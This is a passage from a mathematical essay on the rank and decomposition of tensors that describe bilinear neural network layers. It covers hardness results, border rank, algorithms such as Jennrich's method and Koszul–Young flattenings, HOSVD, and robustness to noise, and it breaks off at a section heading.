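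Nobody has proved hardness for large factors, and Swernofsky sketches an argument, which goes back to Boris Alexeev, Michael Forbes and Jacob Tsimerman, for why this is difficult. Unless it used randomness, a reduction proving such hardness would also yield explicit tensors of high rank, which are themselves difficult to construct. Some n × n × n tensors have rank at least n²/3, because the tensor has n³ entries and each term supplies only about 3n adjustable numbers. Yet in the families that mathematicians could write down explicitly, the rank grew only in proportion to n.

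Much stronger hardness results exist for a related problem. The slices of an interaction tensor span a space with one matrix for each output direction, and the problem is to find the direction whose matrix has the lowest rank. In *Strong Inapproximability for a Promise Rank Problem*, Guruswami, Ren and Tang (2026) show that, over a finite field, this lowest rank is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor, even when the space is known to contain a matrix of rank one. Their theorem does not cover real numbers, and the lowest rank in the space is a different quantity from tensor rank.

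### Why even the best single term is hard to find

Now suppose we fix the number of terms and allow some error, which we measure by adding up the squared differences between entries. The simplest case is a single term σ u ⊗ v ⊗ w, where u, v and w have length one. Write T(u, v, w) for the sum of all products Tᵢⱼₖuᵢvⱼwₖ. For given directions the best choice of σ is T(u, v, w), and the squared error is then

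‖T‖² − T(u, v, w)²,

where ‖T‖² is the sum of the squared entries of T. Finding the best term therefore means finding the three directions with the largest T(u, v, w). This largest value is the spectral norm of the tensor. For a matrix it is the largest singular value, which is easy to compute. For tensors with three indices it is NP-hard, like the best rank-one term, and Hillar and Lim show that both problems remain NP-hard for symmetric tensors.

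A small bilinear layer shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a group of people, some of whom are friends. Give the layer one input per person and one output per pair of friends, and let each output be the product xᵢxⱼ of the two friends' inputs. In the symmetrised interaction tensor, every output direction has a symmetric interaction matrix, and for a symmetric matrix the best u and v are the same up to sign. With the best output direction for a given u, T(u, u, w)² equals the sum of uᵢ²uⱼ² over all pairs of friends. The numbers uᵢ² are nonnegative and add up to one. Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus proved in 1965 that the largest possible value of this sum is

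½(1 − 1/c),

where c is the size of the largest group of people who are all friends with one another. For three mutual friends, each uᵢ² is 1/3 and the sum is 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, as the formula predicts. The strength of the best single term therefore reveals c, and finding large groups of mutual friends is a standard NP-hard problem.

Recovering c takes high precision, however, because the values for c = 300 and c = 301 differ by only about one part in 90,000. Hillar and Lim's result on approximating the spectral norm also concerns high precision. It excludes a relative error of about 1/(2N²), where N is the length of the input. This rules out any method whose running time is polynomial in both N and the inverse of the error, but it leaves open whether one percent accuracy is feasible.

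A recent result suggests that accepting an approximation does not avoid the hardness for very large tensors. *From Reverse Detection--Estimation Gaps to Computational Lower Bounds for Norm Approximation* (2026) shows that, if an unproved conjecture holds, the approximation factor of any suitable polynomial-time method must grow with the tensor's size p, roughly as the fourth root of p when there are three indices. The bound also divides by a very high power of log p, so it only matters when p is extremely large and does not constrain methods for tensors of the size found in networks.

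### Two terms that approach a sum of three

Using two or more terms brings a further complication that matrices do not have. Consider a layer with outputs bd and ad + bc. Three hidden units can compute these outputs, one for each of the products bd, ad and bc, but two cannot. If both outputs were combinations of two products, each product would be a combination of the outputs. A product has a coefficient matrix of rank one, while any combination that includes ad + bc has one of rank two. Both products would therefore have to be multiples of bd, and they could not produce ad + bc.

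Two hidden units can nevertheless come as close as we like. Let P = (b + εa)(d + εc) and Q = bd, for a small number ε. Then

(P − Q)/ε = ad + bc + εac,

and Q gives the other output exactly. With ε = 0.01, the only mistake is an extra 0.01ac.

The border rank of a tensor is the smallest number of terms needed to approximate it arbitrarily closely. For a matrix, it always equals the rank. The tensor above has rank three and border rank two, and *The Fascinating World of 2 × 2 × 2 Tensors* (2025) proves the same for every tensor that a change of coordinates turns into this one. The first published example of a border rank below the rank, from 1979, was a tensor of rank six that sums of five terms can approximate arbitrarily closely. Such cases are useful for designing fast algorithms. *Depth-first search for tensor rank and border rank over finite fields* (2024) explains that an approximate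 decomposition of a small matrix multiplication still leads to an exact fast method for large matrices, with almost no increase in running time.

The gap between rank and border rank can be as large as we like. Suppose that each hidden unit may raise one linear function of the input to the k-th power, and that the target is x₁ᵏ⁻¹x₂. Exactly k such units are necessary, which is the symmetric rank of the corresponding tensor with k indices. To approach the target with two, expand

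(x₁ + εx₂)ᵏ = x₁ᵏ + kεx₁ᵏ⁻¹x₂ + ½k(k − 1)ε²x₁ᵏ⁻²x₂² + …

Subtracting x₁ᵏ removes the first term, and dividing by kε leaves

((x₁ + εx₂)ᵏ − x₁ᵏ)/(kε) = x₁ᵏ⁻¹x₂ + ½(k − 1)εx₁ᵏ⁻²x₂² + …

As ε shrinks, every term after the first on the right goes to zero. The left side still has only two powers, but their coefficients, 1/(kε) and −1/(kε), grow without bound.

For k = 3 and ε = 0.001, the coefficients are about 333 and −333. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the two units contribute about 334.33 and −333.33, and the result is 1.001 instead of 1. This is a poor explanation of x₁²x₂, even though it is short and accurate. Each unit alone computes approximately a large multiple of x₁³, and their near-cancellation leaves approximately x₁²x₂. The explanation is also fragile because in 16-bit half precision, a common format for network weights, neighbouring numbers around 333 are 0.25 apart, and rounding alone could obscure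 the answer.

*Tensor Rank and the Ill-Posedness of the Best Low-Rank Approximation Problem* (de Silva and Lim, 2008) shows that whenever sums of r terms converge to a tensor of rank above r, some of the terms must grow without bound.

*Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) proves that border rank equals rank for tensors that meet Kruskal's condition, which requires the vectors in the terms to be sufficiently independent and makes the terms unique. For tensors in general, *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists the complexity of border rank as open.

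### When no best approximation exists

Complex multiplication, the layer with outputs ac − bd and ad + bc, has rank three over the real numbers. It has no best approximation with two products, each a linear function of a and b times a linear function of c and d. The products P and Q above give the outputs −bd and ad + bc + εac. The first output is missing the term ac and the second has an extra εac, so the squared error in the coefficients is 1 + ε². A smaller ε always reduces this error, but no pair of products brings it to 1 or less. For every approximation, there is therefore a better one with larger coefficients.

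De Silva and Lim prove that no 2 × 2 × 2 tensor of rank three has a best two-term approximation. They also show that, among larger tensors with three indices, those without a best two-term approximation fill a region of positive volume. A tensor with random entries therefore has a positive probability of lacking one, and a small change to the entries of a tensor in such a region does not help. Measuring the error differently does not help either. A best approximation always exists for matrices and for approximations by a single term, although finding the best single-term approximation of a tensor is NP-hard.

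The volume result is easy to confuse with border rank. Complex multiplication has border rank three, so sums of two terms cannot get arbitrarily close to it. They can get arbitrarily close to a nearby tensor with outputs −bd and ad + bc, which has rank three and border rank two.

Tarasov and colleagues write that in practice people choose the number of terms by heuristics and often require the terms to be nonnegative, perpendicular or sparse to make the fit more stable. A simpler remedy is to limit the size of the terms, where a term's size is the product of the lengths of its vectors. Arefin and colleagues show that, in their setting, a best approximation always exists if the sizes add up to at most a fixed number B. Under this limit, the error is also positive whenever the width is below the exact rank. As B increases, the error shrinks towards the error without a limit, which may be zero.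 A penalty on large terms therefore gives "how many terms?" a definite answer, but the answer depends on the penalty.

### Why a loss plateau does not prove that more units are needed

If a network with m units keeps a small error however long it trains, the target may need more than m units. Arefin and colleagues tested this inference on the monomial x₁ᵏ⁻¹x₂ for k = 2, 3, 4 and 5, with every width from 1 to k + 2. They fitted the polynomial's coefficients directly, so there was no sampling noise, and kept the best of five restarts for each of two random seeds.

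Units that multiply a power of one linear function by another linear function (untied units) fitted the target to machine precision at width one for every k. Units that take a power of a single linear function (tied units) behaved as follows:

- With one unit, the loss stayed clearly positive.
- From two units up to k − 1, it was small but not zero, about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, apart from one outlier at k = 4.
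- For k = 2 and k = 3, it dropped to machine precision at exactly k units. For k = 4 this took five units, one more than necessary.
- For k = 5, it never reached machine precision, not even with seven units.

The researchers then gave the failed runs five times as many steps, and the losses stayed within ten percent of their earlier values. These are solid plateaus by the usual standards, but their causes differ. With one unit, the error cannot get arbitrarily close to zero because a single term cannot approach the target. With two to k − 1 units, it can, but the loss plateaus because it is difficult to follow the coefficients towards infinity. With five or more units at k = 5, an exact solution exists, but the optimizer did not find it.

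A follow-up on x₁²x₂ also recorded the size of the largest term in the best fit. It measured the fit by relative squared error, weighted to match the entries of the tensor.

| Tied units | Relative squared error | Size of largest term | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.39 | positive |
| 2 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹² | 83 | zero, but out of reach |
| 3 | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.47 | zero |

The jump from 0.39 to 83 and back to 0.47 is what border rank predicts. One can even identify the two-unit solution. A symmetric version of the limit above,

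((x₁ + εx₂)³ − (x₁ − εx₂)³)/(6ε) = x₁²x₂ + ⅓ε²x₂³,

has coefficients of about 83 when ε = 0.002, and its relative squared error is then 5.3 × 10⁻¹². This is almost exactly the fit that the optimizer found. Along this path, doubling the coefficients divides the squared error by sixteen.

A large final loss does not prove that a target needs more units. Two untied units are enough for x₁³x₂ + x₃³x₄, yet eight restarts all ended at a loss of 0.25. In a longer run of forty restarts, ten found the exact solution. Proving that a target needs more units requires a lower bound, for example from the rank of a matrix built from the tensor.

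### Fast algorithms when the number of terms is small

Song and colleagues found algorithms with guarantees for every tensor, including those without a best approximation. Let OPT be the smallest squared error that k terms can reach or approach. The aim is a squared error of at most (1 + ε) × OPT, where ε is now the tolerance. When OPT is zero, this would require an exact decomposition, so the guarantee also allows an extremely small fixed error on top.

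If the output may have more than k terms, the problem is easy:

1. Lay the n × n × n tensor out as a matrix with n rows and n² columns, and take about k/ε random combinations of its columns. With high probability, combinations of these few vectors can serve as the first vectors of k nearly optimal terms.
2. Do the same along the second index.
3. Pair every vector from step 1 with every vector from step 2, and find the third vector for each pair by ordinary least squares.

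The result has on the order of k²/ε² terms. With further shortcuts, the running time is proportional to the number of nonzero entries, plus n times a polynomial in k/ε, which is hardly more than the time needed to read the tensor. The algorithm succeeds with probability at least 2/3, and repeating it makes failure unlikely.

This tradeoff is excellent for compressing data but worse for explaining a layer. With k = 10 and a tolerance of ten percent, k²/ε² is 10,000, so a layer that ten terms describe well might get a decomposition with thousands.

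Getting exactly k terms costs more. Song and colleagues write each unknown vector as a combination of the random vectors, which leaves on the order of k²/ε unknown numbers, however large n is. They then minimise a polynomial in these unknowns with a general method whose running time is exponential in their number. The total is

(nonzero entries + n × poly(k/ε) + 2 to the power O(k²/ε)) × nᵟ,

for any fixed δ > 0. This requires a nearly optimal solution whose vectors are not astronomically long, since otherwise the algorithm could not write them down in time. The running time is polynomial in n as long as k²/ε grows no faster than log n. For three terms and a tolerance of one half, k²/ε is 18, and 2¹⁸ is about 262,000. For ten terms and a tolerance of ten percent it is 1,000, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps are out of the question. (Both figures leave out the constant hidden in the O.)

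These algorithms do not contradict the hardness of finding the best single term, because for k = 1 their running time is exponential in 1/ε. They also guarantee only a relative error, which can be small even when the best term has not been found. In the layer built from friendships, each output adds ½ to ‖T‖², while the best single term removes less than ½ from the squared error. With 1,000 friendships, the best term lowers the error from 500 to no less than 499.5. An algorithm that returned no term would be within about 0.1 percent of the optimum, so a one percent guarantee does not show that an algorithm has found the strongest interaction. A relative-error guarantee is informative only when a few terms account for a large share of the tensor.

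## Which tensors can be decomposed efficiently?

Håstad designed his tensors to be hard, but many other tensors have structure that a fast method can exploit. Several methods find a sum with the fewest terms in polynomial time and prove that no shorter sum exists. Each method requires the vectors in the terms to satisfy a condition, which usually limits the number of terms. The tensors below are n × n × n unless stated otherwise, and "polynomial time" mostly means a polynomial number of arithmetic steps on exact numbers.

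### Reading the terms from eigenvectors

The oldest of these methods handles up to n terms. Most people call it Jennrich's algorithm, although, as Koiran and Oliveira (2025) point out in *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem*, Robert Jennrich did not discover it, and the first published version seems to date from 1993. Suppose a tensor is the sum of r terms uᵢ ⊗ vᵢ ⊗ wᵢ, and that

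- the vectors u₁, …, uᵣ are linearly independent,
- the vectors v₁, …, vᵣ are linearly independent, and
- no two of the vectors w₁, …, wᵣ are multiples of each other.

Then the rank is exactly r, the terms are unique, and the algorithm finds them.

Take the case r = n. Choose random weights x for the slices along the third index and add up the slices with these weights. The result is the matrix

M(x) = Σᵢ (wᵢ·x) uᵢ ⊗ vᵢ.

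Replacing the weights x with a second random choice y changes the coefficients from wᵢ·x to wᵢ·y but leaves the matrices uᵢ ⊗ vᵢ the same. The product M(y)M(x)⁻¹ therefore multiplies each uᵢ by (wᵢ·y)/(wᵢ·x), so the uᵢ are its eigenvectors and these ratios are its eigenvalues. The condition on the wᵢ makes the n eigenvalues different for almost every x and y, so each has only one eigenvector, up to scaling.

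As an example, consider a layer with the outputs

y₁ = 2ac + 3bc − bd and y₂ = 4ac + 2ad + 5bc + bd.

The first output's coefficient matrix M₁ has rows (2, 0) for a and (3, −1) for b, and its columns correspond to c and d. The second output's matrix M₂, laid out the same way, has rows (4, 2) and (5, 1). Random weights are generally the safe choice, but the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) also work for this tensor and keep the numbers small.

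1. The product M₂M₁⁻¹ has rows (5, −2) and (4, −1).
2. Its eigenvalues are 3 and 1, with eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, 2). The first factors of the two products are therefore a + b and a + 2b.
3. Solving the linear equations M₁ = (1, 1) ⊗ p + (1, 2) ⊗ q gives p = (1, 1) and q = (1, −1). The second factors are c + d and c − d.
4. The same equations for M₂ give (3, 3) and (1, −1), so the second output uses the products with weights 3 and 1.

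The layer computes

y₁ = (a + b)(c + d) + (a + 2b)(c − d) and y₂ = 3(a + b)(c + d) + (a + 2b)(c − d).

Two hidden units replace the four products ac, ad, bc and bd. One hidden unit would not be enough, because M₁ already has rank two. If a tensor has fewer than n terms, a generalised inverse replaces M(x)⁻¹.

The condition on the wᵢ fails when two hidden units write to the same output direction. Their eigenvalues are then equal, and every nonzero vector in a plane is an eigenvector, so the eigenvectors no longer single out the two units' directions. Koiran and Oliveira extended the algorithm to this case. It still computes the rank, and for each output direction it recovers the sum of the matrices uᵢ ⊗ vᵢ from the units that write to it, but the split of that sum into individual products is arbitrary.

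### Two slices are easy, and three may not be

The same calculation fails over the real numbers for complex multiplication, which has outputs ac − bd and ad + bc. The product M₂M₁⁻¹ has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). This matrix is a quarter-turn rotation, so it has no real eigenvectors, but it has two complex ones, with eigenvalues i and −i. For the layer with outputs bd and ad + bc, whose border rank is two, the matrix M₁M₂⁻¹ has only one eigenvector, even over the complex numbers.

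*An Efficient Uniqueness Theorem for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition* (Koiran, 2024) gives the general rule. If some linear combination Z of a tensor's n × n slices Z₁, …, Zₚ is invertible, the tensor has rank n exactly when the matrices Z⁻¹Zₖ commute with one another and each has a full set of eigenvectors over the allowed numbers. This explains why complex multiplication has rank two over the complex numbers but not over the reals, and why computing bd and ad + bc together needs three products over either.

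With two slices there is only one such matrix apart from the identity, so the matrices commute automatically. In the late 1970s Dmitry Grigoriev and Joseph Ja'Ja' worked out the rank of every two-slice tensor, including those whose matrix has too few eigenvectors to be diagonalized. The rank follows from a standard form for pairs of matrices, which a computer can find in polynomial time. The rank is n for almost every complex n × n × 2 tensor and never more than 3n/2.

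Nobody has a comparable theory for three slices. Håstad's reduction does not settle this case, because the number of slices grows with the formula whichever way one cuts the tensor. Koiran wrote that the complexity of tensor rank seems to be unknown for any fixed number of slices, such as three or four, and this still appears to be true. *Polynomial Bounds on Degeneration Order from Commutativity Properties of Tensor Slices* (2026) proves new border rank results for some tensors with three slices, but these limit the powers of ε needed in an approximating sum and do not determine how hard it is to compute the rank.

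### When the shortest decomposition is unique

Matrices never have unique terms once the rank exceeds one. For any number t,

u₁ ⊗ v₁ + u₂ ⊗ v₂ = u₁ ⊗ (v₁ + tv₂) + (u₂ − tu₁) ⊗ v₂,

and every t gives a different pair of terms. With a third index this trick stops working unless w₁ and w₂ are parallel, because v₂ can no longer move from one term to the other.

Joseph Kruskal's theorem of 1977 gives a broader guarantee of uniqueness than Jennrich's conditions. The k-rank of a list of vectors is the largest k such that every k of them are linearly independent. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have k-rank two, but replacing (1, 1) with (2, 0) lowers it to one, because two of the vectors are now parallel. Let k₁, k₂ and k₃ be the k-ranks of the first, second and third vectors in a sum of r terms. If

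2r + 2 ≤ k₁ + k₂ + k₃,

then the rank is r and the terms are unique.

A matrix of rank two or more never meets the condition k₁ + k₂ + k₃ ≥ 2r + 2. It is a tensor with a single slice, so k₃ is 1, and since k₁ and k₂ are at most r, the sum is at most 2r + 1. A 4 × 4 × 4 tensor with five terms can meet the condition, since 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 = 2 × 5 + 2. In general, the condition allows up to 3n/2 − 1 terms for an n × n × n tensor, about 50% more than Jennrich's method.

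For almost fifty years the theorem came without a fast algorithm. Earlier algorithms took exponential time when the three k-ranks were about equal, and Aditya Bhaskara and colleagues offered $100 in 2014 to anyone who could settle whether a polynomial-time method exists. Sivan (2026) found one in *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization*. For three indices, it works as follows:

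1. Choose random weights for all three indices. Contracting the tensor along each index in turn gives three matrices, which go into one 3n × 3n matrix with suitable signs. Each term contributes a piece of rank two.
2. Build a second matrix in the same way, from random weights that the first matrix sends to zero. It consists of the same pieces with different coefficients.
3. Multiply the second matrix by the inverse of the first, restricted to the space where an inverse exists. The product has one eigenvalue for each term, and its eigenvectors form a plane that reveals the term's three vectors.

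The algorithm also works under a weaker condition due to Benjamin Lovitz and Fedor Petrov. For every group of s ≥ 2 terms, the dimensions of the spaces spanned by the group's first, second and third vectors must add up to at least 2s + 2. There are exponentially many groups, but a standard optimisation method can check the condition in polynomial time by finding the worst one. Checking Kruskal's own condition, by contrast, is NP-hard.

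After finding a decomposition, a computer can therefore easily check the weaker condition. If it holds, this proves that the terms are unique and that no shorter sum exists. Such easily checked proofs probably do not exist for every tensor, but they do for this large class. A decomposition that fails the check could still be the shortest.

### Perpendicular terms and the power method

The singular value decomposition has a direct counterpart for some symmetric tensors. A tensor is orthogonally decomposable if

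T = λ₁ v₁ ⊗ v₁ ⊗ v₁ + … + λᵣ vᵣ ⊗ vᵣ ⊗ vᵣ,

where the vᵢ have length one and are perpendicular to one another. There can be at most n terms. A simple iteration finds them: start with a random vector x, contract two of the tensor's indices with x, rescale the resulting vector to length one, and repeat.

This works because each step squares the coefficients of x. If x = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, one step replaces each cᵢ with λᵢcᵢ², apart from the rescaling. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 and a start at 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂, the ratio of the second coefficient to the first begins at 1.33 and grows to 1.78, 3.16, 10 and 100 in four steps. After two more steps the vector is v₂ to eight digits. The same iteration on a matrix replaces cᵢ with λᵢcᵢ, so with equal λ's the ratio would stay at 1.33. Unlike a matrix with equal singular values, the tensor determines its individual terms.

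After finding one term, the method subtracts it and repeats the search on what remains. Since the terms are perpendicular, subtracting one leaves the others intact. This greedy subtraction is unreliable for tensors in general, which is one reason finding the fewest terms is hard.

Orthogonally decomposable tensors are rare. For n = 10, a full set of perpendicular directions and their weights has 55 adjustable numbers, while a symmetric 10 × 10 × 10 tensor has 220 independent entries. If the vectors are linearly independent but not perpendicular, a change of coordinates can sometimes make them perpendicular. Statisticians do this when they fit a model with hidden causes, using a matrix of averages computed from the same data to find the right change.

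### More terms than dimensions

An overcomplete tensor has more than n terms. Jennrich's method cannot handle one, since more than n vectors in n dimensions are never linearly independent. Yet these tensors usually still have unique terms. According to Borsoi and colleagues, almost every sum of r terms is the only one of its length as long as r is below n³/(3n − 2), rounded up, minus one. The rounded-up value is also the rank of almost every complex tensor of this size (for n ≠ 3), and it is close to n²/3. Efficient methods reach far fewer terms, and how many depends on what one assumes about the vectors:

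- **Generic vectors.** The method must succeed for all choices except a set of measure zero.
- **Smoothed vectors.** An adversary picks the vectors, and a little random noise then shifts them. The method must cope with vectors that are almost, but not exactly, in a bad position.
- **Random vectors.** Each vector is independent and points in a random direction.

Koiran's algorithm was the first to decompose generic overcomplete tensors with three indices in polynomial time. Before it, nobody knew how to handle even 1.01n terms. It starts from Volker Strassen's observation that extra terms prevent the matrices Aₖ = Z₁⁻¹Zₖ from commuting. Strassen proved that the rank is at least

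n + ½ rank(A₂A₃ − A₃A₂).

Consider the outputs ac + bd, ac − bd and ad + bc. The first slice is the identity, so A₂ has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), and A₃ has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The difference A₂A₃ − A₃A₂ has rank two, so the tensor's rank is at least 2 + 1 = 3. Koiran's idea is to enlarge the matrices until they commute. One extra row and column are enough here:

| Enlarged A₂ | Enlarged A₃ |
|---|---|
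| (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (0, −1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |

The original matrices are still in the upper left corners, and the enlarged ones commute. They therefore share three eigenvectors, which Jennrich's method finds. One of them is (−1, 1, 1). Dropping its last entry gives (−1, 1), which corresponds to the product (a − b)(c − d). The other two eigenvectors give the remaining products. For generic tensors with at least four slices, Koiran's method finds the right enlargement by linear algebra whenever there are at most 4n/3 terms. For three slices, no efficient method was yet known, even for 1.01n generic terms.

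Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024) raised the limit to almost 2n terms in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings*. A flattening arranges the entries of a tensor in a matrix, possibly with repetitions and changed signs, so that the tensor's rank can be estimated from the matrix's rank. The simplest example is a single slice, an n × n matrix. Each term adds at most one to its rank, so it can detect at most n terms. Strassen's flattening is 3n × 3n and each term adds two to its rank, so the limit is 3n/2 terms. Koszul–Young flattenings extend this pattern with a parameter q, and their limit is n(2q + 1)/(q + 1), which is 5n/3 for q = 2 and approaches 2n as q grows.

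However, the matrices become very large. For q = 10, the limit is about 1.91n and the matrix has 352,716n rows. The guarantee also takes effect only for large tensors. Koiran calculated that with 18 slices, the fewest the method accepts, the guarantee covers 14n/9 − 1,458 terms, which is more than 4n/3 only when n is above 6,561.

Kothari and colleagues also proved that, for any flattening of this type, each new term can raise the matrix's rank by the same amount only up to 2n terms. If the matrix's entries can be polynomials of degree d in the tensor's entries, the limit rises only to a constant times n, where the constant depends on d. A different kind of method could still handle more terms.

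### Random terms and the n^1.5 limit

Tensors built from random vectors are easier to decompose because the vectors are nearly perpendicular. For n = 10,000, two random vectors of length one typically have an inner product of about 0.01. If x, y and z are the three vectors of one term, that term contributes 1 to T(x, y, z), while each other term contributes about 0.01³, or a millionth. Even a million other terms, with random signs, add up to only about 0.001. T(x, y, z) is therefore largest when x, y and z are close to the three vectors of a single term, and decomposing the tensor means finding these maxima.

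This maximisation is hard in general, so sum-of-squares methods replace it with a larger convex problem that a computer can solve, then turn the solution back into vectors. In 2016 Tengyu Ma, Jonathan Shi and David Steurer used this approach to decompose tensors with up to about n^1.5 random terms, but the convex problems are slow to solve. *Fast algorithm for overcomplete order-3 tensor decomposition* (Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that reaches the same number of terms, up to logarithmic factors, with ordinary linear algebra. It takes about n^6.05 steps, which is roughly 10¹² for n = 100 and 10²⁴ for n = 10,000.

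These methods do not carry over to smoothed vectors. The random shifts can be much smaller than the vectors, so an adversary can start with many vectors that point in similar directions. T(x, y, z) may then be largest at points far from every term.

*Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials* (2022) gives evidence that n^1.5 terms is a real limit for efficient algorithms. It studies symmetric tensors with random terms, one of them slightly larger than the rest. Polynomials of degree about log n in the tensor's entries can estimate the larger term when there are far fewer than n^1.5 terms, but not when there are far more. For tensors with k indices, the threshold is n^(k/2). Many successful algorithms for noisy problems amount to computing such polynomials, so their failure suggests that other methods may fail too. This does not prove that the problem is hard,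 and exact algebraic methods such as Gaussian elimination beat low-degree polynomials on some problems without noise.

With four indices the gap between generic and random terms disappears. The entries of an n × n × n × n tensor fit naturally into an n² × n² matrix, and known algorithms decompose generic tensors with up to a constant times n² terms, which matches the threshold for random ones. With three indices a large gap remains:

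| Assumption on the terms | Method | Most terms | For n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular and symmetric | power method | n | 10,000 |
| Independent along two indices | Jennrich | n | 10,000 |
| Generic, at least four slices | Koiran | 4n/3 | 13,333 |
| Kruskal or Lovitz–Petrov condition | Sivan | 3n/2 − 1 | 14,999 |
| Generic, with n large enough | Koszul–Young flattenings | almost 2n | 14,097 with 18 slices |
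| Random | sum of squares, spectral methods | about n^1.5 | about 1 million |
| Generic, for comparison | no efficient method known | about n²/3 (generic rank) | about 33 million |

The limits also depend on the tensor's shape. If the third index has at least as many values as there are terms, the slices usually span the same space as the matrices uᵢ ⊗ vᵢ, so finding the terms means finding the rank-one matrices in a known space. Koiran notes that a method of Nathaniel Johnston, Lovitz and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan does this for up to (n − 1)²/4 generic terms. It can therefore efficiently decompose a 100 × 100 × 2,450 tensor with 2,450 generic terms, while no method in the table except those for random vectors can handle a 100 × 100 × 100 tensor with 250 generic terms.

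### What HOSVD and Tucker decompositions compute

The higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD), which Sharkey suggested for bilinear layers, works for every tensor because it solves a different problem. It begins by laying the tensor out as a matrix with n rows and n² columns, where each row contains all the entries with one value of the first index. Let R₁ be the rank of this matrix, and R₂ and R₃ the ranks of the corresponding matrices for the other two indices. The triple (R₁, R₂, R₃) is the multilinear rank. Three ordinary singular value decompositions give perpendicular directions for each index, and rewriting the tensor in these directions leaves a smaller R₁ × R₂ × R₃ block G, the core:

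Tᵢⱼₖ = Σₐ Σ_b Σ_c Gₐ_b_c Aᵢₐ Bⱼ_b Cₖ_c.

Any decomposition of this form is a Tucker decomposition, whether or not the columns of A, B and C are perpendicular. A CP decomposition is the special case in which the core G is zero except where all three indices are equal. In general, every entry of the core can be nonzero, and each nonzero entry is a separate interaction, so a 10 × 10 × 10 core can have a thousand interactions.

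The multilinear rank bounds the tensor rank but does not determine it. The tensor rank is at least the largest of R₁, R₂ and R₃ and at most the product of the two smallest. Complex multiplication has multilinear rank (2, 2, 2), so these bounds allow a tensor rank of two, three or four. The HOSVD does not narrow the range, because it returns another 2 × 2 × 2 block. A generic n × n × n tensor has multilinear rank (n, n, n), but its tensor rank is near n²/3.

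A Tucker decomposition is also not unique, because one can rotate the columns of A and undo the rotation in the core. The HOSVD uses particular perpendicular directions, but the terms of a short explanation need not be perpendicular. In the example solved with Jennrich's method, the first factors were (1, 1) and (1, 2), which no pair of perpendicular directions can match.

Dropping the directions with the smallest singular values gives an approximation whose squared error is at most three times the smallest possible for a core of that size. Finding the best smaller core is NP-hard in general, because with a 1 × 1 × 1 core the problem is to find the best rank-one approximation, which is already NP-hard.

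### When the number of terms is fixed

The HOSVD also shows why tensors of small rank are easy to decompose. A tensor that is a sum of k rank-one terms has a core no larger than k × k × k, and a shortest decomposition of the core gives a shortest decomposition of the whole tensor. For k = 10, this leaves 1,000 cubic equations in 300 unknowns, however large n is. General methods solve such systems over the real numbers in time exponential in the number of unknowns, which is 3k². For any fixed k, the total running time is therefore polynomial in n.

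Bhargava and colleagues proved a much more general result about arithmetic circuits. A tensor corresponds to the polynomial Σ Tᵢⱼₖ xᵢyⱼzₖ, and a decomposition writes this polynomial as a sum of products of linear functions, one for each term. Computer scientists call this a depth-3 circuit, because it adds, multiplies and adds again. Their algorithm reconstructs the smallest such circuit from the polynomial's values alone. It handles tensors with any number of indices, even when the full tensor has too many entries to store. A similar algorithm finds symmetric rank.

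*Tensor Reconstruction Beyond Constant Rank* (Peleg, Shpilka and Volk, 2022) extends the result to ranks that grow very slowly with the size of the problem. It bounds the running time by a polynomial in the size times a tower of exponentials, k^(k^(k^O(k))), where k is the rank. Even if the constant hidden in O(k) is one, the tower for k = 3 has more than three trillion digits. For more than a handful of terms, these results show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time but don't provide a usable method.

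### Which guarantees survive noise

Tiny random errors in every entry give almost any n × n × n tensor a rank of about n²/3 or more. A method for noisy tensors therefore has to recover vectors close to those in the original terms rather than aim for the exact rank.

How well this works depends on how distinct the terms are. The earlier layer with outputs bd and ad + bc + εac has exactly two terms. For ε = 0.01, the eigenvalues in Jennrich's method are 0 and −0.01. Changing the coefficient of ac in the first output from 0 to −0.00003 makes both eigenvalues complex, and the tensor no longer has a real two-term decomposition. In the example with eigenvalues 3 and 1, an error of this size would change only about the fifth digit of the answer.

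In smoothed analysis, small random shifts keep the vectors away from these bad positions with high probability. Kothari and colleagues list several proofs that variants of diagonalisation tolerate noise after the shifts, for tensors with three and four indices. They left open whether their own algorithm does too, and one of its main subroutines has no noise-tolerant analysis. Koiran left a detailed analysis of numerical error to future work. Sivan's theorem assumes exact real numbers and exact eigenvalues, so it is not yet a guarantee for measured data or rounded weights.

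Tensors with nearly perpendicular terms have some of the strongest guarantees of efficient decomposition. Borsoi and colleagues note that power iteration decomposes perturbed tensors of this kind in polynomial time. It finds the terms one at a time, so errors in early terms can affect later ones. *Learning Mixtures of Linear Dynamical Systems via Hybrid Tensor-EM Method* (2025) uses simultaneous matrix diagonalisation, which finds all the terms together. This method contracts the noisy tensor with several random vectors instead of two, then looks for one change of coordinates that makes all the resulting matrices as close to diagonal as possible.

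In *Globally Convergent Jacobi-Type Algorithms for Robust Approximate Diagonalization of Higher-Order Cumulant Tensors*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) rotate two coordinates at a time to maximise the sum of the absolute values of the tensor's diagonal entries. In several experiments, this recovered the original signals better than other methods, particularly at higher noise levels. They also prove that the rotations converge from any starting point where no diagonal entry is zero, though not necessarily to the best solution.

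The HOSVD is stable for every tensor, because noise changes a matrix's singular values by no more than the size of the noise. If the large and small singular values are far enough apart, the important directions are stable too. One can therefore safely compress a noisy tensor and then look for terms in the core, but the remaining noise still limits how well any method can distinguish similar terms.

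## How well does search find short decompositions in practice?

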